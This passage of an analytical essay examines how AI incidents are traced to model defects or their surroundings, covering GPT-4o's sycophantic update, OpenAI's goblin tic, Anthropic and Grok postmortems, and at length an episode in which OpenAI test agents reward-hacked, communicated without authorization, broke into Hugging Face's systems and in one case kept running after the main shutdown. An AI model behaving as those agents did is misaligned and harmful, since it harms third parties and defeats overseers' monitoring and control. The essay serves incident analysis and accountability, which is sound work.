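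Patches are a plausible cause of the disruptions. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also attributed the disruptions to companies patching on a much larger scale. But the increase in patches does not prove that they caused these failures, and many organizations presumably installed similar ones without trouble. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) quotes an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, who thinks the outages were ordinary cascading failures unrelated to AI writing or shipping code. Walker also reports that the week had the most user complaints in a year, but that the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. The apparent wave of outages may therefore be partly a coincidence.

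Even if rushed repairs were the cause, it would be odd simply to blame AI. The models would have found real flaws, as intended. People then chose how quickly to install the repairs and how much to test them. One executive told Forlini that this was a failure of implementation, because whoever approves a repair sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagreed, comparing the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. They disagreed about whether the organizations took a sensible risk, which examining the AI models alone could not settle.

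### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, someone can ask a model for a persuasive email without revealing whether its link will lead to a shop or to a page that steals passwords. A developer could prevent the fraud only by stopping the model from writing persuasive emails at all. Email filters and other defenses outside the model can examine the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the protection there.

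Safety engineers had reached a similar conclusion about older machines. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* describes safety as a property of the whole technical and social system. It mentions unreported accidents and an operator who couldn't see that a patient was in trouble because a camera was unplugged.

But the Therac machines also support the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, since the Tyler fault was present in the Therac-20 before it became deadly in the Therac-25. Trained models can also carry faults between products, and probably faster, because many companies build on the same model. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers release pre-trained models for general use, and that other companies then use them for specific purposes the developers never examined. If a model tends to guess when it meets an obstacle, it may do so in a coding tool, a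 hospital scheduler and a bank's help desk. Each company can add its own safeguards, but it has to discover the problem first.

The two positions are compatible if "safe" and "defective" mean different things. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, whether a model's behavior hurts anyone depends on its surroundings, but how it behaves under given conditions is a property of the model that developers can test. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, where a person conceals the purpose of a request, and weaker for accidents like the PocketOS deletion, where nobody wanted the model to do what it did.

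### Naming a defect that someone can test

Mullin's statement is hard to use because almost any finding would fit it. "AI caused the outages" could mean that an attacker used a model, which better defenses might prevent; that a model wrote bad code, which more careful review might prevent; or that people broke their own systems while repairing flaws a model had found, which a slower repair schedule might prevent. A more useful claim would be that the software Chase released on 16 November included code that a model had written and no engineer had tested. Chase could check that claim against its own records and might find it false.

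A claim that a model is defective should identify the model's version, the conditions, what the model does and how often. For example, "When its login details don't work, this version looks for others without asking in 30 of 100 trials" (the numbers are invented) is specific enough, while "The agent went wrong" is not. Other engineers could repeat the trials with different surrounding software, and the developer could repeat them after retraining the model.

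Nissenbaum worried that people would hide behind the technology, and being specific about it also makes that harder. A company that blames "AI" leaves customers and investigators with little to ask next, but if it names a particular tendency in a particular model, they can ask when the developer first saw it, whether anyone tested for it before release, and who decided to release the model anyway.

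## Tracing a failure to the model itself

To show that a model has a particular defect, an investigator has to reproduce the bad behavior and check that it comes from the model rather than from the software and instructions around it. To explain the defect, the investigator also has to find the training data or reward that produced it, but few published accounts include this step.

A model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different results, and one run without the failure proves little. An agent that deletes something important in one of every 1,000 tasks would still have about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a deletion, and an investigator who stopped there would probably clear it of blame. The trials also have to match the original situation, including the files and error messages the agent encountered, which outsiders rarely have.

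To test whether the model contributed to a failure, investigators can keep the instructions, tools and files the same and swap in another model, or an earlier version of the same one. If only one of them misbehaves, something about that one contributes to the failure. Investigators can then keep the model and change its surroundings to learn where else the fault appears. Many failures depend on both the model and its surroundings, so an investigator who stops the behavior by deleting an instruction has found one cause but hasn't ruled out the model as another.

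Finding the source of a failure in training is the hardest part. Once Hager could trigger the Therac-25's fault at will, AECL could find its cause in the code. The developer of a trained model has to search the training records for suspicious examples or rewards, but many changes go into each version, and the records show only which ones might have mattered. The direct test is to train the model again without the suspect material and see whether the failure goes away. For a leading model, that can take months and a great deal of money.

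*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) ran this kind of test on smaller models, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later stages of training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they could attribute the differences in behavior to it. They could not show how much of a particular commercial model's misbehavior comes from such text, since commercial models are trained differently and usually for much longer.

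### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published two explanations of the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and only the second lets readers trace the failure back to training. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and gave little detail. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, had also found it thin, but he compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good outage postmortem.

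OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

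The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training or test objective in a way its developers did not intend.

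The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test that OpenAI required before release measured it, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please its raters should have done well on it.

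Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favorable numbers and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision, without identifying who made it.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it updated the system prompt to limit the effect quickly, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had only changed the prompt, outsiders could easily have concluded that the prompt was the problem.

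Users got more balanced answers after OpenAI returned to the old version, which is good evidence that the fault came with the update but doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, and did not report training any versions with individual changes left out. If the changes caused the fault in combination, leaving out one at a time might not have been enough to identify the cause. Three changes give eight possible versions to train and compare, and ten give 1,024.

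Most of the remedies aimed to catch such a fault before release. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the metrics look good. That rule might well have stopped the April update. In its first post, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback, but its second post contains no specific change to the reward signals.

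### The goblins

OpenAI got much further in tracing a less serious fault. Its models had begun mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how staff found the cause.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word when they checked for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the model's release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Staff did not find the increases especially alarming, and OpenAI apparently did not investigate further at the time.

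Goblins appeared much more often in GPT-5.4's responses. This time, staff noticed that most of the mentions came from conversations in which the user had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as a response without that setting.

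The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. That explained some of the goblins, but not those that appeared without the prompt, so OpenAI looked at training. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It tended to give higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

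OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop, in which the reward made creatures more common in the model's responses and OpenAI then reused some of those responses as examples for further training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

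This is much better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because comparing responses to the same task rules out the task as an explanation. It isn't conclusive, since responses that mention goblins are probably also more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness instead. Training a model without the reward would have settled the question. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, which is consistent with the feedback loop but doesn't prove it.

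OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in Codex an instruction to suppress the creatures. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so outsiders can check for a model-level defect unusually easily by comparing the model's behavior with and without it.

Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to count. A word search can't detect flattery or a readiness to guess, so an investigator needs people or another model to judge each response, and those judges make mistakes. The fault was harmless, which presumably made it easier to publish. If it had been dangerous, the months between the first count and the explanation would have mattered much more.

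### Faults outside the model

Anthropic had to answer the opposite question in September 2025, when users complained that Claude had become worse. It replied that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone", as InfoQ (2025) reports, and described three bugs that had overlapped in August and early September:

| Bug | Models affected |
|---|---|
| A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, with 16 percent of requests affected in the worst hour, on 31 August |
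| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| A hidden fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips, disrupted the choice of likely next words | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

An unofficial summary with the same title as Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, gives more detail about the routing error. Starting on 5 August, 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were wrongly sent to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the error far more common. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Their later requests were likely to go to the same server, so some people were affected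 much more than others. The error affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

These figures support Anthropic's explanation well. Customers were using the same model, but how often they encountered the routing error depended on how their requests reached it. If the model itself had deteriorated, quality should have dropped everywhere. But finding three real bugs doesn't establish that they "alone" were responsible. For that, Anthropic would need to show that requests unaffected by the bugs were as good as before, or that complaints returned to normal after the repairs. Anthropic did write on its status page on 12 September that it saw no ongoing issues (*Model output quality*, 2025).

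Seven months later, Anthropic investigated another wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code, and again placed the causes outside the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The company said customers who used its API directly were unaffected. Engineers tested the instruction by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

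Even ordinary bugs can be hard to reproduce. Two unrelated experiments hid the discarded reasoning from Anthropic's own staff, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. But a reviewer could find this bug by reading the code, which was not possible with the goblins. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty changes and the surrounding code to review.

The instruction to write less is harder to classify. Anthropic had added it because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so the fault was in a workaround for one of the model's traits. InfoQ (2026) also reports a view that training was partly at fault because it reinforced answers that sound plausible and confident over answers that match the source. Anthropic's tests of the prompt could not rule that out, since they covered what the company had changed around the model, not how the model behaved before those changes.

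xAI went further than Anthropic in separating a failure from its model, on weaker evidence. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology from Grok's account, which gave the root cause as an update to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot" and called this "independent of the underlying language model". The update had been active for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that "deprecated code" had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. Musk had promoted an update as a significant improvement only days earlier.

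The important part of this code was ordinary text. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes it as an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt. Willison (2025) quotes a fuller statement from Grok's account, which attributed the behavior to three lines after "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part to see what changes. The lines told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply engagingly, like a human. According to the statement, they led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

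Ablation is the right method, although the statement didn't say how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. The results suggest that the instructions were a cause, but they can't show that the model played no part. xAI may well have been right that the update left the model unchanged, but another model given the same three lines might only have been rude. xAI could have checked by giving the same lines and posts to other models and to earlier versions of Grok, then counting how often each misbehaved. If Grok goes from bluntness to praising Hitler more readily than other models do, removing the lines did not change that tendency.

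### Sorting the causes of one incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, adapts research on human factors in accidents to consider the model and its surroundings together. It divides the causes of a failure into three groups. System factors are choices in training, development and design that make an agent prone to fail. Contextual factors are outside conditions and inputs that trigger the failure. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task, such as misunderstanding what the user wants.

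The PocketOS deletion has plausible causes in all three groups:

| Group | Possible causes | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System | A tendency to guess, acquired in training; scaffolding that let the agent send the command | Repeated trials with other models and other scaffolding |
| Contextual | Login details that did not match; a stray token with broad permissions; an API that required no confirmation | Railway's logs and the files the agent read |
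| Cognitive | The agent treated the deletion as safe without checking what it would remove | What the agent wrote before it acted, rather than its later "confession" |

Crane and Railway both concentrated on the contextual causes, which they could see and repair. An investigator using the framework would have to fill in the other rows or admit they were empty. The framework also discourages stopping at "the agent guessed", because a cognitive error still has to be explained by training, design or circumstances. It doesn't show how much each cause mattered, so the investigator has to go back to running trials to find out.

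People can agree on the causes and still disagree about their importance. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes such a disagreement over incidents in which agents hacked systems. Mitchell, one of the experts quoted, emphasizes the people who equipped the agents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, is more concerned that the agents repeatedly took useful routes their operators had not authorized. Agents from several developers did this, which suggests to him that the behavior is more than a quirk of one company's training. That is a good point, but the pattern would also fit Mitchell's view if the developers had all set up their tests in similarly permissive ways. Running the same agents under stricter conditions, with an explicit ban on leaving the test, would help decide between the two views.

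### What METR says an investigation needs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, published a proposal for root-cause investigations of AI incidents on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones.

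Some of METR's questions are about the extent of the misbehavior. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They should also find out whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model worked together, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't answer the last question from a record of what happened, so METR wants them to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations. It also asks for complete transcripts or the original test environments, and for interviews with staff.

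METR would also ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behavior, whether it emerged suddenly during training, and whether the developer's planned changes would reliably address the cause. OpenAI's second post on GPT-4o would not have answered the last question well, because the new tests it described might detect flattery without removing the incentive for it. To look for similar behavior in the training data, METR wants investigators to have a language model label the examples according to written instructions. This could find a habit such as guessing, which a word search would miss.

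For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and measuring how the resulting model behaves. If the behavior disappears, the missing data was probably a cause, but the data may have contributed even if the behavior persists, because something else in training could be enough to produce it. For instance, an investigator who removed only OpenAI's Nerdy reward and left the reused responses in place might have found just as many goblins and wrongly concluded that the reward played no part.

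Investigators would also need to examine earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Copies saved at different stages of training could show when the behavior first appeared and which changes came just before it, but developers would have to keep those copies and let outsiders use them.

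METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. Its own inquiry at OpenAI was one of these narrower ones and did not cover earlier incidents from training (beSpacific, 2026).

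## Several accounts of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

METR published its proposal a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code and a limited amount of internal data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, did some of it.

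People explaining the incident mostly agree on what happened but disagree about whether the main failure was in the software, the models or the company, and about which words describe it honestly.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

Most of the chronology comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Staff noticed signs of trouble three times before an alert led them to stop the tests.

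| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent communicating without authorization, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no action |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs over two days |
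| 7 July | | Restarted the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing they recognized | The intrusion into Hugging Face went ahead |
| 19 July | A third alert, about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face |
| 23 to 29 July | One copy of the research model still running after the main shutdown | Shut it down on 29 July |

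OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage and decided to restart did not know that the agents' communication was significant, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. This is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands. An early call for congressional oversight in Tech Policy Press said the important choices had "presumably landed on Altman's desk", referring to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That may be true of the decision to build and test such a model, but OpenAI has not shown how far up the company the early alerts went. Even if they never reached Altman, he might still be responsible for running a company in which alerts could fail to reach the people in charge.

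The July repair resembles AECL's new switch on the Therac-25, in that responders fixed a fault they understood and went back to work. OpenAI's responders repaired the service but left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents had unauthorized ways to communicate and reach the internet, and by 8 July agents had found new ways to do both. One would expect this from a defect in the model, and few published postmortems contain evidence this direct. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the repaired service still had other weaknesses and the test still gave the agents the same reasons to look for them.

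The advice of 27 June is easy to condemn in hindsight. Because the test asked agents to hack, staff may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. They may also have become used to such incidents. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, quotes an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If staff had become used to them, this could be an example of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. OpenAI has not published what the on-call staff were thinking, so these explanations remain guesses.

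### What the companies and outside researchers blamed

Hugging Face published the first account on 16 July, when it could tell that an AI agent was probably responsible for the attack but not whose agent it was. Its statement, which KQED quotes, described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and said they matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies realized that they were investigating the same incident only on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. LawAI, a legal research organization, uses the incident to argue for better rules on sharing such information.

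Hugging Face's early account treats the event as an ordinary intrusion, with an attacker to identify and lock out. OpenAI's report adds that the agents exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that its users had left exposed online. Investigators would probably have named those as the causes if the intruder had been a criminal, and Hugging Face has to fix them either way. But they don't explain why a model taking a test went to Hugging Face at all, and only OpenAI had the records to answer that.

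OpenAI published its technical report with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company blamed both software and models. The agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's program, which OpenAI ran inside its research systems. OpenAI also named four patterns of misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended. These were reward hacking, persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

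OpenAI said its own training had encouraged some of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely in future. OpenAI searched its records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

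The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also did not use monitors to read the agents' chains of thought in these tests, although it already did so in many of its training runs.

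OpenAI's remedies cover security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In these documents OpenAI promises specific changes to training, which it did not do in its second post on the flattering GPT-4o. It intends to reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It also paused some reinforcement learning and put its largest planned run on hold. Responders who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. That rule would have applied to the decision of 27 June if someone had classed the alert as severe.

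OpenAI says much less about its staff. It doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue, who approved the restart, or whether anyone was under pressure to get results quickly. The technical report leaves the handling of such incidents to a separate review that was still under way. OpenAI therefore put off the question of its employees' responsibility, much as Crane, writing about PocketOS, put off the question of the model's. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post OpenAI published the same day says they "should have".

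The public also learned about the earlier warnings in stages. OpenAI employees revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the activity began in May, and the August report added that staff had seen some of it at the time (Fortune, 2026). In September, Fortune (2026) described another episode, involving a German wiki, which OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose. Researchers inferred from the evidence that employees had probably found out and shut those agents down. If the researchers were right, these employees intervened when their colleagues in June did not, and it would be useful to know why.

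METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a narrower question. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, studied what the agents did and why, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The report therefore has little on whether OpenAI's managers or safeguards were to blame. Because there was so much material, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they warn that these analysis agents were often unreliable.

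The accounts disagree about the agents' motive. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could get a passing score. OpenAI's shorter post is closer to METR's view. It says most of the agents already had the right answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

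The two motives call for different remedies. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI could store them more securely. Hiding the answers would not have helped much if the agents wanted to pass a task that nobody could complete, and OpenAI's plan to reward a model for stopping is more relevant to that motive. An investigator who had seen only which files the agents copied would probably have concluded that they were stealing the answers.

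News outlets and databases gave shorter accounts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized the missed warnings, while CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had found a failure of alignment as much as of security. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, gives the shortest explanation, attributing the attack to the AI system's "malfunction". The word suggests that something broke, but OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded similar behavior. Malfunction was a natural guess in July, before OpenAI had explained anything.

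### The case against "rogue" and "misaligned"

Nguyen, Meyer and two colleagues (2026) think that most of these explanations start from the wrong premise. Their paper, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, summarizes a longer report on the incident for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. They treat the incident as a case of "AI model hazards," their term for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

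Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model has no intentions or knowledge of its own. Its outputs result from human decisions, and people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and the limits on what they could do. Words such as "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" suggest an independent culprit and lead investigators to ask first why the model behaved as it did. The incident then looks new and unforeseeable, which helps the company's defense because it is hard to blame someone for failing to prevent what nobody could have expected. Nguyen and colleagues would start instead with what managers decided and what they knew at the time.

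Their best evidence is the chronology. They count 64 days from the first sighting in May to the shutdown of the last copy of the model on 29 July, with several chances to stop in between. They also point to OpenAI's firing of three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. By Allspaw's reasoning, such dismissals could keep other employees quiet, so an investigator should find out why OpenAI fired the researchers.

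Two details in the chronology make OpenAI look somewhat worse than the evidence supports. OpenAI took about 54 days to begin stopping the tests, on 19 July, and spent the other ten on a slow and incomplete shutdown. More importantly, Nguyen and colleagues write in their entry for the 27 June alert that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages. METR counted those messages between 8 and 13 July, after the restart, so the on-call staff in June could not have known about them. Hindsight makes this an easy mistake, and it doesn't change the main point, because the staff had seen enough to ask for a pause.

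Others had objected to the language much earlier. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) called "going rogue" a convenient phrase for AI companies, because people who think agents act on their own may forget who is responsible for them. Klonick (2026) warned in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the incident would lead regulators to the wrong fixes. Scientific American quoted the security expert Alan Woodward: "Was this really running amok? No". Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considered the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would have preferred an account in the dry style of an NTSB crash report.

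*Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio's essay in Cybernetic Forests, makes the argument in more detail. OpenAI removed the safeguards, set tasks that no model had solved, gave the agents no way to quit, and left them an indirect route to the internet. Salvaggio worries that these decisions disappear behind a "system from nowhere". He goes too far in saying that OpenAI did not monitor the test, since its security tools raised alerts in June and July. Staff carried on after those alerts, which is arguably worse for OpenAI than a failure to monitor.

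He also points out that most of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model, so they were not independent and could all make the same mistake. He means this as a reply to excited talk about a "swarm", but it is also a good reason to examine the model. If many copies share a tendency, the company can't dismiss the behavior as one unlucky run.

Gravestein objects to the word "misalignment" because he thinks it shifts accountability from the maker to the technology. When a toaster catches fire, he writes, we call it a faulty product and don't say it is misaligned with human values. He is right that the maker should answer for the fire, but the maker's engineers still have to find out what is wrong with the toaster, and calling it a faulty product doesn't help them do that.

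Calling the model "rogue" suggests that it rebelled, which nobody has shown, and gives engineers nothing to test. "Misaligned" can be just as empty, but OpenAI used it for particular habits and gave evidence that some of them grew during training. Those findings also count against OpenAI, because it designed the rewards. Calling the model "misaligned" therefore doesn't necessarily protect the company, since a lawyer could use the findings to argue that it built a product with a known kind of defect.

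### The case that OpenAI understated the misalignment

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made nearly the opposite complaint in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI understood it had a problem but wrongly considered it "mostly prosaic", meaning that ordinary engineering could solve it. He also noted that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'.

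He mainly disputes OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. He argues that two of the three will always be present. Any large collection of tasks will include some that are broken, and developers deliberately train models to be persistent because persistence is useful. He concludes that a model has to behave well even when its developers make mistakes, because one that behaves well only when every task is solvable and every reward is correct will eventually misbehave again.

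OpenAI's own evidence supports him. Agents had reached the internet without permission in May and taken over an internal service in June, so by July the combination was no longer very rare. People at OpenAI also had some reason to expect some tasks to be impossible, since ExploitGym's creators had said a fraction might be.

Mowshowitz also distinguishes a model that cannot cheat from one that doesn't try to. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, which removes those opportunities to cheat, but the model may keep looking for others. He thinks many of OpenAI's planned changes to training are good and go further than he expected, but he doubts that correcting behaviors one at a time will be enough for much more capable models. He prefers Anthropic's attempt to give its models a general character, though the incident doesn't show whether that would have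 worked better.

CNAS likewise sees the incident as a sign that AI systems' capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them reliably. This would be more worrying than poor management, because a company can replace its managers or rewrite its procedures faster than researchers can solve a problem they don't yet understand.

### Whether both can be right

The two accounts are largely compatible because they answer different questions. Nguyen and colleagues ask who should answer for the harm, while Mowshowitz asks what is wrong with the models. A company can be fully responsible for a model even if it doesn't know how to remove the model's defect. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) hold both views in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. They call the test procedures at OpenAI and other companies dangerously inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm, and they identify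 alignment as an unsolved technical problem that makes such tests dangerous. They propose legal oversight of how companies develop and test models before release.

The two sides also agree on the facts more than their language suggests. Of all the failures in the report, Mowshowitz was most alarmed that teams saw the agents communicating and let the work continue. Nguyen and colleagues build their case on the same failure.

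Both accounts can draw on an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident. It measured how often its models attacked systems outside the test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the same system prompt and surrounding software as in ChatGPT. This suggests that ordinary safeguards would have made a great difference, and that OpenAI chose to run the test without them. But OpenAI did not report that the behavior disappeared. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. The real number could have been lower, since agents influenced one another and a few might never have started, but a single agent might also have been enough to carry out an attack.

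According to Cybernetic Forests, about 95 percent of the agents involved came from the research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had run equal numbers of both for equally long, this would be strong evidence that something particular to the research model made it more dangerous. But readers don't know how many agents OpenAI started from each model, or how much time and computing power they had, so they can't tell whether the research model was more prone to this behavior or just had more opportunity.

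The two views do conflict about the future. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence these agents could not be controlled. That is true in that OpenAI shut them down, and better isolation or a quicker decision would probably have prevented this attack. But OpenAI's staff believed in early July that they had the agents under control, and within days this turned out to be false. People who expect models to keep getting better at finding such weaknesses have some reason to doubt that better procedures will always be enough.

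OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors used in its investigation, and a monitor should do well on a case its designers have studied. It might do much worse on a new kind of misbehavior. An earlier alert also wouldn't have been enough by itself, because the staff had already received two alerts and restarted the tests.

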